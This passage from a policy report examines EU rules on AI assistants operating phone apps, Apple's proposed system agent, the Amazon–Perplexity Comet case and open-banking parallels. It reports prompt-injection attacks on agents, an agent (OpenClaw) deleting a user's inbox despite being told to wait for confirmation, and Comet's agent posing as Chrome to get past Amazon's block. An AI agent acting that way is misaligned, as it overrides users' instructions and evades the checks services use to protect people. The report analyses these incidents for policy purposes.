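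Google's security managers returned to the subject in August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, writing that the final measures undermined Android's security (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). According to MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026), Google wanted itself and phone makers to keep handling vetting, certification and enforcement for access to microphones, cameras, screens and device controls. It also urged the Commission to consult cybersecurity experts and reconcile the order with the EU's other security rules.

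The order already gives Google much of this for device controls, but Google has a stronger case on microphones, cameras and screens. Live data from them is one of the 11 features, but not one of the five for which Google can require certification. An assistant could fail certification for controlling the device and still ask the user for a continuous view of the screen. Reading the screen can do a lot of harm on its own, as the Sturnus trojan showed.

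It is odd to require a certificate for changing the screen's brightness but not for viewing everything on it, even though the gap is smaller than it first looks. Android already lets ordinary apps record the screen after asking the user, and competitors will have to meet the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google's services. Google can also still use the general exception for integrity if it can justify a restriction.

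Google might also respond by offering Europeans less. ICLE warned in May that a company forced to choose might withdraw a risky feature from its own services rather than open it to everyone. After the decision, Dirk Auer, ICLE's director of competition policy, wrote in *EU’s Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026) that Europeans could end up with fewer assistants. By November 2026, Gemini's screen automation had not reached any EU country. This is consistent with the warning, but Google often introduces features gradually, and the delay may have other causes.

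Certification reduces the pressure to withdraw features, because Google no longer has to open screen automation to either everyone or no one. ICLE made its argument against the draft, which required evidence of a risk before Google could restrict access. ICLE pointed out that such evidence rarely exists before a new kind of harm occurs. This criticism is fair in general but weak for prompt injection, which researchers have measured many times.

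### The appeal

Google's parent company Alphabet and its Irish subsidiary challenged the decision in the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026, asking the court to annul all or part of it (Case T-639/26). Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the decision as under appeal and records no later step.

Under EU law, a Commission decision stays in force during a court challenge unless the court suspends it, so Google has to keep preparing the draft terms for February. General Court cases often take more than a year, so competitors could be using screen automation before the judges decide whether the Commission had the power to require it. Developers have to decide whether to build products on access that a court might later remove, a risk that OpenAI can bear more easily than a company with ten employees.

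### What the order leaves open

The order settles much more between Google and its competitors than between assistants and the apps they operate. Through structured integration, an assistant can perform only tasks that both the user and the app's developer have chosen to make available. Developers likewise decide what to share in the central store of app data. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. Assistants might therefore be able to press the buttons in a supermarket's app even if the supermarket has declined to write a function for them.

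The Commission expects assistants to benefit app developers by bringing them more customers. Many developers will benefit, but a bank worried about fraud or a shop that earns money from advertising may disagree. Many Chinese developers refused to let ByteDance's assistant operate their apps. European developers would want to know whether they could also refuse, and whether they could block one assistant while allowing another.

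Google's list of target apps complicates this further, because some of the developers on it may have agreed to work only with Gemini. Equal effectiveness seems to require that competitors be able to operate at least the same apps. But an airline that lets Gemini use its app hasn't necessarily agreed to let in every certified assistant. If the airline objects to the others, Google could keep them out of its app, leaving competitors with a shorter list, or give every assistant the same list anyway. The principle that competitors must get what Gemini gets doesn't settle which is right, since the airline is a third party to the dispute between Google and its competitors.

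The order doesn't specify who pays for an assistant's mistakes either. A certificate might lead users to trust an assistant more, but if it booked the wrong non-refundable flight, the certifier, Google and the developer could all deny responsibility. The EU's data protection and product security laws still apply, but they weren't written to settle disputes of this kind.

The UK and Japan also have laws aimed at large digital platforms. The G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) lists the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 among such laws. That Act has no direct equivalent of Article 6(7). It lets the competition authority set separate requirements for each company it designates, so downloaded assistants would need a new decision to gain a right to this access in the UK. Japan's smartphone law is closer to the European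 one because it bars Apple and Google from denying other companies equivalent use of operating-system functions, with exceptions for purposes such as security and privacy.

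## Apple's refusal of direct access and its alternative

The Commission's order applies to Google but not to Apple, which doesn't let other companies' assistants operate iPhone apps. In its May 2026 submission on the draft Android measures, Apple said it would not accept the same risks on iOS. It proposed that competitors' assistants send their requests to software that Apple controls. Apple and the Commission have not agreed on this, and Apple has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones in the EU.

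### What an assistant can do on an iPhone

An iPhone user can install ChatGPT or Gemini and share the screen with it. The assistant could then point out the button that repeats last week's grocery order, but the user would have to press it. Android's accessibility services let a downloaded app send taps to other apps, and iOS has no equivalent. According to Apple, iOS also doesn't let apps draw over one another, which prevents the kind of overlay attack that SharkBot used.

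App Intents, Apple's system for structured integration, lets a supermarket's developer offer Siri an action such as repeating an order. According to a developer's post on Apple's forum, *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, Siri must find the right action, fill in the details, handle errors and ask for confirmation before customers can rely on such an action.

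Other companies' assistants cannot freely search for these actions and call them. They can start a shortcut, a sequence of actions that the user has put together in Apple's Shortcuts app. That might be enough to order the same items every week, but a shortcut could not handle sold-out yoghurt unless the user had planned for it.

Siri AI, which Apple released with iOS 27 in September 2026, can search messages, emails and apps before taking complex actions, according to Brussels Signal's *No smart AI assistant on Apple in EU due to DMA regulations* (2026). To do this, it builds a semantic index of the user's communications and data, which lets it search by meaning as well as by exact words. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes this description from the French site Numerama, which interviewed Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak.

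Competitors can get some of the same information in other ways. The software developer Michael Tsai points out in *No Siri AI in EU* (Tsai, 2026) that people can already give an AI app the login details for their email account. This gives the app access to the mail server, which is riskier than letting it search the emails stored on the phone. Apple's iMessage is the main exception, because outside apps can't log in to it. Apple's restrictions therefore protect iMessage conversations well, but they do less to protect email, where they mostly make competing assistants harder to build and set up.

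### Apple's case against the draft Android measures

In its submission, Apple acknowledges that the draft measures had no legal effect on it but warns the Commission against applying them to iOS later. Much of the submission concerns microphones, battery life and intellectual property. Apple's case against letting assistants operate other apps depends on four claims: that this would break the sandbox, that attackers can deceive AI agents, that users cannot judge such permissions, and that only the operating system can enforce limits across the whole phone.

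Apple compares the sandbox to a set of sealed compartments and argues that an app that can operate all the others would give an attacker a way into the whole phone. This is a fair objection to the draft, which would have opened screen automation to any app for any purpose. It applies less to a system like Computer Control, which can confine an assistant to the apps it has named.

Apple's main example is SharkBot, but that trojan used an accessibility service, which Android already offered. Siri AI also crosses the sandbox to search a user's apps and act in them, so Apple accepts that some software can safely have this power, as long as Apple built it.

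Apple also argues that when software imitates a user's taps, neither the user nor the operating system can spot malicious commands. Banks do have this problem, but an operating system that delivers the taps itself can record which assistant sent them. Android, for example, creates the hidden display where a Computer Control session runs.

There is strong evidence that attackers can deceive agents. Apple cites the public competition in which participants defeated all 13 models, and a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that developers may never properly fix prompt injection. Apple also describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, disclosed in January 2026, in which an email containing hidden instructions made the assistant leak personal data after a single click. Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox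 of a director at Meta, who had told it to wait for confirmation.

None of this shows that competitors' assistants are more dangerous than Siri AI, which also reads messages from strangers and can act on what it reads. Cory Birdsong, whom Tsai quotes, asks how Apple can call an assistant secure when it has private information, reads outside content and can use the internet. Apple's answer is that Siri AI runs partly on the phone and partly on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says extend the iPhone's privacy protections to the cloud. These protections limit who else can see the data, but they would not necessarily stop Siri AI from obeying an instruction in a message.

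Apple supports its claim about consent with a survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 205 people decided what data to share with AI agents. Nobody gave the right permissions for every type of data, and 90 percent gave too many. When an agent wrongly said it needed certain data, 78.2 percent agreed to share it. This fits the experiment by Fratantonio and colleagues, in which participants switched on an accessibility service without noticing.

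The draft would have made it harder for users to choose well, because developers could have asked for consent inside their own apps and in their own words. This would have helped anyone disguising a trojan as an antivirus app. Apple also points out that one person's consent can put others at risk, as the Doubao assistant's access to WeChat did. It compares relying on individual consent to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes.

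The survey is good evidence against relying on consent alone, but weaker evidence against asking users at all, because some requests are much easier to judge than others. Most people can understand a request to let an assistant use the supermarket's app for one order, but few could work out what permanent access to everything on their phone could lead to. Apple's own proposal also includes asking the user to confirm some actions.

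Apple's strongest argument is that only the operating system can enforce limits everywhere, since a developer cannot guarantee how a deceived assistant will behave. Zou and colleagues, who had no phone platform to protect, reached a similar conclusion when they designed Aura.

But Apple argues that the platform owner must also decide which assistants get access. It says that handing vetting to an independent body "removes the referee from the pitch". Apple's own assistant competes with the ones it would vet, so Apple is not a neutral referee. An operating system can also enforce rules that someone else has written, for example by checking for a certifier's digital signature before giving an assistant access.

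Apple is right to worry about accountability, though, and the Commission's final order still doesn't specify who is responsible for a certified assistant's mistakes. Regulators could reduce this problem by deciding that in advance. Leaving the vetting to platform owners wouldn't solve it, because Google already vets assistants for Computer Control and still holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes.

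The submission also identified a serious gap in the draft. The draft required Google to open the features to all apps but let it verify only those from Google Play, so a trojan's developer could have avoided verification by distributing the app from a website.

Apple wrote its submission two months before the Commission let Google require certification for screen automation and four other sensitive features. That change addresses much of the criticism about unvetted apps, so the submission is a poor guide to what the final order requires. Apple also had a commercial reason to oppose the draft. It was about to introduce its own assistant, and it complained in the submission about "free-riding" by competitors who would use technology that platform owners had paid to develop.

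### How Apple's system agent would work

Apple's alternative, which it later named the Trusted System Agent, is an AI agent built into the operating system. A competitor's assistant would describe what it wanted in ordinary language, and Apple's agent would decide what to carry out and how much information to return. The competitor's assistant would not get direct access to the user's data or apps. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple presented limits on assistants' access to data as a way to protect privacy.

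Apple has published only an outline of the design. Following that outline, the grocery order might work like this:

1. The user asks a competitor's assistant to reorder last week's groceries, and the assistant passes the request to Apple's agent.
2. Apple's agent checks whether the assistant may use the supermarket's app, then finds the order. The assistant doesn't see the app's screen or the user's other orders.
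3. The yoghurt has sold out, so Apple's agent sends the assistant a list of substitutes. The assistant chooses one and asks the agent to place the order.
4. Apple's agent checks that the order matches the request and asks the user to confirm the payment. It then places the order or refuses to.

This would protect the user. Apple's agent would return only the information needed for the order, so a product review with planted instructions might never reach the competitor's assistant. If the assistant still requested a gift card, Apple's agent could detect that last week's order didn't include one. A malicious assistant could not watch the user's banking app or press the button that confirms the payment.

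However, Apple's agent would depend on the assistant to report the user's request accurately. If someone tricked the assistant into reporting that the user wanted a gift card, the agent would have no reason to object, and only the user could catch the mistake, when asked to confirm. Apple could address this by giving its agent the user's original words, but then Apple would learn more about what people say to its competitors' assistants.

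Attackers could also try to deceive Apple's agent, which would have to read messages and app content. Because every assistant would rely on the same agent, a successful attack could affect users of any assistant, but Apple could fix the weakness for all of them with one update.

Competitors would also depend on how well Apple's AI interpreted their requests. The developer Kyle Howells, quoted by Tsai, gives the example of asking an assistant for directions to a swimming place that a friend suggested in a message. The assistant could not search the messages itself, so Apple's agent would have to identify the right one. Howells argues that Apple's model would then do the intelligent part of the task, which removes much of the benefit of choosing a better assistant.

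Apple says this arrangement would let developers compete on the quality of their AI, because they would no longer need to build their own way of operating the phone. This seems reasonable for simple tasks. A small company could offer a grocery assistant without working out how to press buttons safely in hundreds of apps. The argument is less convincing for the swimming request, where most of the work is finding the right message.

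The greatest drawback is the power Apple would gain over its competitors. Its agent would handle every action their assistants took, so Apple could learn which tasks were popular and build them into Siri. Apple could also refuse requests that hurt its business, such as one to move a user's photos from iCloud to another company's service. Outright refusals would attract complaints, but small disadvantages would be harder to prove. If Apple's agent asked for confirmation three times when a competitor's assistant placed an order and once when Siri did, many users would find the competitor's assistant annoying.

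If Siri had to send its requests through the same agent, under the same rules, Apple would have less opportunity to do this and more reason to make the agent fast and reliable. Apple promises competitors equivalent ways to start their assistants and show them on the screen, but its submission contains no such commitment about Siri's requests. Apple also rejects the idea that platform owners should go through the same vetting as other developers.

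### Siri AI's absence from iPhones in the EU

According to Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*, Apple proposed the system agent to EU regulators in November 2025 and wanted their approval before starting to build it. On 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that the assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software.

In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Commission for the delay. It said it had offered to launch Siri AI while introducing the system agent over 18 months, and that the Commission had refused this and every other proposal. It also said regulators wanted it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device".

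The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because the DMA does not stop companies from introducing new products. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports his view that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption. He said granting it would have denied other assistants an equal chance with iPhone users.

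These accounts are mostly compatible. Apple did offer a plan, but under it Siri AI would have launched before competitors had equivalent access. The Commission is correct that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, but Apple would have risked a fine by launching it on those terms. Tsai compares Apple's request with the rules of its own App Store, where Apple doesn't approve apps that break its guidelines even if their developers promise to comply later.

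The two sides also disagree about how seriously Apple pursued the idea. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed Siri AI with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June, and a Commission spokesperson called the talks constructive. But MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) cites a Commission official who said Apple had provided little detail about how the agent would work. The official feared that Siri AI would become entrenched before others could compete, for "at least two years if not more". Apple told Numerama in June that none of its engineers were working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors. This makes its offer look less firm, although a company might reasonably hesitate to build something regulators could reject.

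Apple can fairly point out that Google got more time. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* reports that Google launched Gemini's Android features in Europe without waiting for an agreement, and that Europeans can use them while Google works on complying. The order gives Google more than a year to do so. However, Google now has a binding timetable, whereas Apple wanted permission to launch based on a product that didn't exist. Google has also held back Gemini's screen automation from the EU, so it has not fully tested whether the Commission would tolerate an early launch of the most sensitive feature.

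The technology writer John Gruber argues in Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* that the easiest way for a company to treat its competitors equally is to withdraw its own feature. ICLE made a similar argument about Google. The Commission can make Apple share what Siri uses, but not offer Siri AI. If Apple withholds it, Europeans get neither Apple's assistant nor a competitor's with the same abilities.

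Apple's warning about "nearly unlimited access" also seems exaggerated. Its own submission describes Article 6(7) as a "parity provision", meaning that competitors can claim only what the platform owner's services use. If Siri AI acts in other companies' apps only through App Intents, competitors would be entitled to call the same actions, but not to press any button on any screen. They could, however, claim access to the index of the user's private data, which is a more serious privacy concern. Joswiak warned that a third party with Siri AI's access could read all of someone's messages and delete their photos.

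The Commission's July decision on Android has probably made a compromise easier. The Commission accepted that Google could test assistants before giving them access to its most sensitive features, so Apple could ask for similar conditions on iOS. The 2025 decision on iPhone accessories is less helpful to Apple, because the Commission rejected the idea that Apple could exclude companies it didn't trust. The Commission has not published a decision explaining how Article 6(7) applies to Siri AI, so both sides can still dispute it.

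Apple's treatment of the Mac makes its position on the iPhone harder to defend. Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026) explains that these devices are not subject to the same gatekeeper requirements. Macs also give outside software much more freedom. In November 2026, Google updated Gemini for Mac so that it could click, type and fill in forms in other apps, according to MacRumors. Gemini works in an isolated window with a live preview, much like Computer Control on Android. Apple could reply that phones need stricter protection because people carry them everywhere and use them to approve bank payments. That would justify tighter limits on assistants on phones than on Macs, but it wouldn't explain why only Apple's assistant could meet those limits.

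The delay also affects European developers, including those who sell mainly to customers elsewhere. They can add App Intents to an iPhone app, but Apple said in June that they would not be able to test the new Siri AI features on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches. *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, a developer's post from August, asked Apple for an approved way to test them.

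This is the second time Apple has delayed AI features in Europe, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). The first set of Apple Intelligence features came out in October 2024 and reached iPhones in the EU on 31 March 2025. Apple has given no date for Siri AI on European iPhones. It added more languages to Siri AI on 26 October 2026 but had announced no launch on those phones by mid-November, and none appears to have followed by early December.

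## Whether a service may refuse an agent that its user has authorised

An operating system can enable an agent to use an app, but the company behind the app may still object. WeChat and Alipay blocked ByteDance's assistant even though its users had approved it. The European Commission's order to Google mentions only the user's consent to screen automation. The same question has come up outside phones. Amazon is trying to stop a browser agent from shopping in its customers' accounts in the United States, while European legislators decided in 2015 that banks must give account access to payment services their customers have chosen.

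### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the assistant to find a product and buy it. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of the case, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Many phone agents work similarly. Only the customer's own browser communicates with Amazon, a fact that later decided the appeal.

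Amazon set out its complaints against Perplexity in a lawyer's letter of 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). According to the letter, Perplexity had placed customers' orders in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, then agreed to keep agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant in the store, identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon added a technical barrier on 19 August and that Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours. Amazon sued on 4 November, arguing that trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

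Kaba wanted control over agents partly for security. Researchers had shown that attackers could trick Comet into leaking data or following phishing links, and Amazon couldn't manage that risk if it couldn't recognise Comet. Kaba also said that Comet might miss the best price and didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The security concern is serious, but the concern about shopping experience is weaker, because a customer who dislikes how Comet shops can stop using it.

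Perplexity replied that Amazon was suppressing a competitor that threatened its income from advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in a court filing, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which points out that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, so it can't tell a customer that another shop is cheaper.

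Amazon presented its demand for identification as a matter of openness, but identification would also have made Comet easy to block. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site. An agent that followed these terms could look at products but couldn't use a customer's account to buy them. This gives developers a reason not to identify their agents, though it doesn't excuse Perplexity's disguise.

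### The user's permission and Amazon's permission

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. On this reading, an agent needs permission from both the user and the service. China's guidelines on dual authorisation follow the same principle.

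Chesney relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had gathered people's Facebook information with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

Chesney's order would have barred Comet's assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected. It never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

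The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main passages. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers had not communicated with Amazon's, so the customer was the person accessing Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminals for using an agent.

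Bristows' *Agentic AI* notes that the court also called Amazon's cybersecurity argument "weak" because Amazon had provided little evidence that the assistant would put it at risk. That judgement was about the evidence Amazon submitted, and experiments on other agents show that the danger is real.

The judges ruled narrowly and did not decide that a customer's permission is enough. As ZwillGen points out, they concluded that Perplexity was not the one accessing Amazon, so they didn't address whether it had acted without authorisation. They left open claims under other laws and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. They also did not order Amazon to admit Comet, so Amazon remained free to detect and block it.

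The reasoning probably helps agents that operate apps on the user's own phone, since the phone would be communicating with Amazon just as the browser did. It may not help an agent that runs a copy of the app in its developer's data centre. Ropes & Gray advise AI companies that an agent is less likely to break the hacking law if the user's device contacts the service. If developers follow this advice, operating-system access will become more valuable to them, because an agent on a phone needs Google's or Apple's permission to operate and one in a data centre doesn't.

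### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. No court appears to have ruled on the new claims by early December.

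A contract claim could succeed even though the hacking claim failed. LinkedIn lost a similar appeal against hiQ Labs, which copied public profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, it later won because hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and obtained $500,000 and a permanent ban.

Amazon may find it harder to show that Perplexity broke a contract. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's terms on agents are addressed to the users who deploy them, so the customers, not Perplexity, would be in breach. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could then sue its own customers. Amazon probably wouldn't want that publicity, but it could threaten to close their accounts, which might deter them.

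Amazon has also shown that it can block an agent without going to court, even when customers have chosen to use that agent. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up about an unauthorised agent. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

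### How European banks lost their veto

European banks once had a similar dispute with services that logged in as their customers. In Germany, online shoppers could pay through Sofort by giving it their online banking password and a one-time code. Sofort logged in to the bank's website as the customer, checked the account and entered the transfer. Budgeting services read bank web pages the same way, a practice known as screen scraping.

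In 2016, the German competition authority found that the banks' terms unlawfully restricted competition by barring customers from entering their passwords and codes on other companies' sites. It accepted that banks could protect their customers, but did not consider these terms a necessary part of a consistent security policy. Amazon's terms on agents resemble the banks' old terms, although a shop's market position and legal duties differ from a bank's.

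By then the EU had adopted its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018. PSD2 brought two kinds of outside service under financial regulation: account information services, which read a customer's accounts, and payment initiation services, which start transfers. If a customer explicitly consents, the bank must give a licensed or registered provider access to the customer's online payment accounts. The provider doesn't need a contract with the bank, so the bank can't use negotiations to keep a competitor out.

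In return, a payment initiation service may not hold the customer's money, change the amount or recipient, or use the data for anything except the service the customer requested. It must also identify itself to the bank each time it initiates a payment. The directive lets a bank refuse a provider only for objective reasons, backed by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access. The bank must tell the customer and report the refusal to its regulator.

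The technical standards in Regulation 2018/389, most of which have applied since September 2019, turned these principles into working requirements:

1. The bank either builds a dedicated interface for providers or lets them use its ordinary customer interface, with a way to identify themselves.
2. The provider proves its identity with a digital certificate from an approved issuer.
3. A dedicated interface must be as available and as fast as the bank's own online service, and the bank may not put obstacles in the provider's way.
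4. If the dedicated interface fails, the provider may go back to the customer interface, still identifying itself. The regulation treats five consecutive requests without a reply within 30 seconds as a sign of failure.

Regulators can exempt a bank from having to let providers fall back on the pages that customers use if the bank's dedicated interface works well. This gives banks a reason to maintain the interface.

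### Obstruction and reform

Many banks complied poorly. In June 2020, nine months after the technical standards took effect, the European Banking Authority published an opinion on obstacles that providers still faced. Some banks made customers prove their identity more often than necessary or type in their account number. Others asked customers to confirm to the bank that they had consented to the provider's service. Together, these extra steps could make a customer give up, even though each might look like a reasonable precaution. In February 2021, the authority told national regulators to take action against banks that had not removed the obstacles.

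The rules also required customers of account information services to repeat the bank's identity checks every 90 days, and some stopped using the services. The EU extended the period to 180 days in 2023.

The UK, which had adopted the directive before leaving the EU, went further in 2017, when its competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to pay for and use a common standard so that providers didn't have to adapt to a different design at each bank. Open Banking Limited, the body that runs the standard, reported more than 15 million users in 2025. Licensed access can therefore reach a mass market, but it's unclear how much the standard contributed, because British banking differs from other countries' in many ways.

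When the European Commission reviewed the directive in 2023, it found mixed results. Providers complained that the interfaces were unreliable, and banks objected to having to build them without being able to charge for their use. The Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation that would list prohibited obstacles and give customers a dashboard where they could see and withdraw each provider's access. Banks would generally have to offer a dedicated interface but would no longer have to maintain a permanent fallback. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the reform in November 2025. PSD2's access rules continue to apply until the replacement takes effect.

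### Where the comparison breaks down

A phone agent can do almost anything the user can in almost any app, whereas a payment service does a few defined things in one regulated industry.

| | Payment service under PSD2 | Phone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Reading payment accounts or starting payments | Whatever the app's screen allows, unless the system sets limits |
| Who checks the provider | A financial regulator | Depends on the platform and country |
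| Who has to give access | Banks and similar companies that offer online payment accounts | In principle, the developer of any app |
| How the provider connects | An interface that the bank must offer | Functions a developer chooses to write, or the screen |
| Responsibility for unauthorised payments | Fixed by law | Depends on the payment method; no general rule covers agents' mistakes |

Banks already had regulators, compliance departments and a legal duty to protect payments before the directive, but a two-person company that makes a recipe app has none of these. Requiring it to build and maintain an interface for agents might cost more than the app earns. A duty not to block screen automation would be cheaper, but the agent would then see everything on the screen, whereas a bank's interface can limit a provider to the account data it is entitled to.

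A bank can also learn more from a payment service's licence than an app developer could from an assistant's certificate. Regulators can check that the payment service doesn't hold customers' money, and the bank can see which payment the service is requesting. An assistant's certificate would have to cover a much wider range of actions.

### The case for and against a veto

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because Comet acts for somebody who already has an Amazon account, whereas a delivery app recruits customers itself and puts the restaurant on its own menu. A closer comparison is sending a relative to the shop with a list, although an agent can visit far more often and is more likely to obey instructions hidden in a product review.

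The Doubao dispute showed that banks, game companies and messaging services can have good reasons to refuse an agent. A bank may also have to refund a fraudulent payment. A company that learns an agent is leaking passwords shouldn't have to wait for a regulator before it acts.

An unlimited veto is a problem because a company can use it for any reason. EFF argues that website owners with broad power over browsing tools could forbid password managers, screen readers and comparison services. It cites an estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. EFF was arguing against the use of hacking law, so its brief doesn't show that companies should have to admit every agent. But its examples apply to technical blocking too, because a shop that blocks an agent from comparing prices takes the same choice away from customers as one that goes to court.

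PSD2 offers a compromise by limiting the reasons a bank may give for refusing access and requiring the bank to justify them. Under a similar rule for apps, a shop could refuse an agent for disguising itself or having a known security flaw, but not for ignoring the shop's advertisements. Companies would still argue about borderline cases, such as an agent that slows down a website, but they would have to produce evidence.

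### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Under European payment law, when a customer reports a payment they never authorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if an outside provider initiated it. The customer doesn't have to work out which company's system failed. If the provider was at fault, it has to compensate the bank. The provider also has to prove that its part of the transaction worked properly, and it must carry insurance or a comparable guarantee.

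This protection wouldn't cover many of the mistakes a phone agent makes. If the agent orders twelve bunches of bananas or books a hotel for the wrong week, and the user approves it without noticing, the payment is authorised and the bank has done what its customer asked. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't help in either case, since it excludes goods that spoil quickly and accommodation for specific dates.

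American law also tends to leave the user responsible. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that allows software to form contracts. According to its official commentary, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit called Comet's assistant a tool when deciding a different question, and it expressly left other forms of liability open. But if courts applied the same reasoning to mistaken purchases, developers would avoid responsibility both for entering the shop's website and for what the agent bought there, which their users would have to pay for.

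A fairer rule would depend on what went wrong. The user should normally pay for an order that they requested and the confirmation screen described accurately. If the agent bought something outside the request or misreported the order, its developer should pay, because only the developer can improve the agent. Liability is harder to assign when the agent followed planted instructions. The attacker is to blame but will rarely be found, and both the agent's developer and the shop that published the malicious review could have done something to prevent the loss. The payment rules suggest refunding the customer first and letting the companies argue over liability afterwards. With a phone agent, it would be better for the developer to pay first than for a small shop that never chose to deal with the agent.

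### What could carry over to phones

Identifying the agent would be the easiest part of open banking to copy. Android already identifies an assistant that calls an app's functions, and it could do the same for screen automation. A bank could then tell a customer's assistant from a trojan using an accessibility service, and a shop could see which developer to contact about a mistaken order.

Identification by itself would also make agents easier to exclude, as the dispute over Comet shows. Agent developers would have more reason to accept identification if the law limited the grounds for refusal. Legislators could apply these limits first to the largest services and to simple actions that concern only the user's own account, such as checking a delivery or repeating an order. Small app developers could still refuse agents, and messaging could have stricter rules.

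Enforcement would be the hardest part to reproduce. Specialist regulators had the power to inspect European banks, yet providers were still reporting obstruction years after the law required access. No comparable regulator supervises shops, airlines, games and messengers together. An app developer could formally comply while adding enough extra confirmations to make an agent useless, and whoever enforced the rule would need the technical skill to notice.
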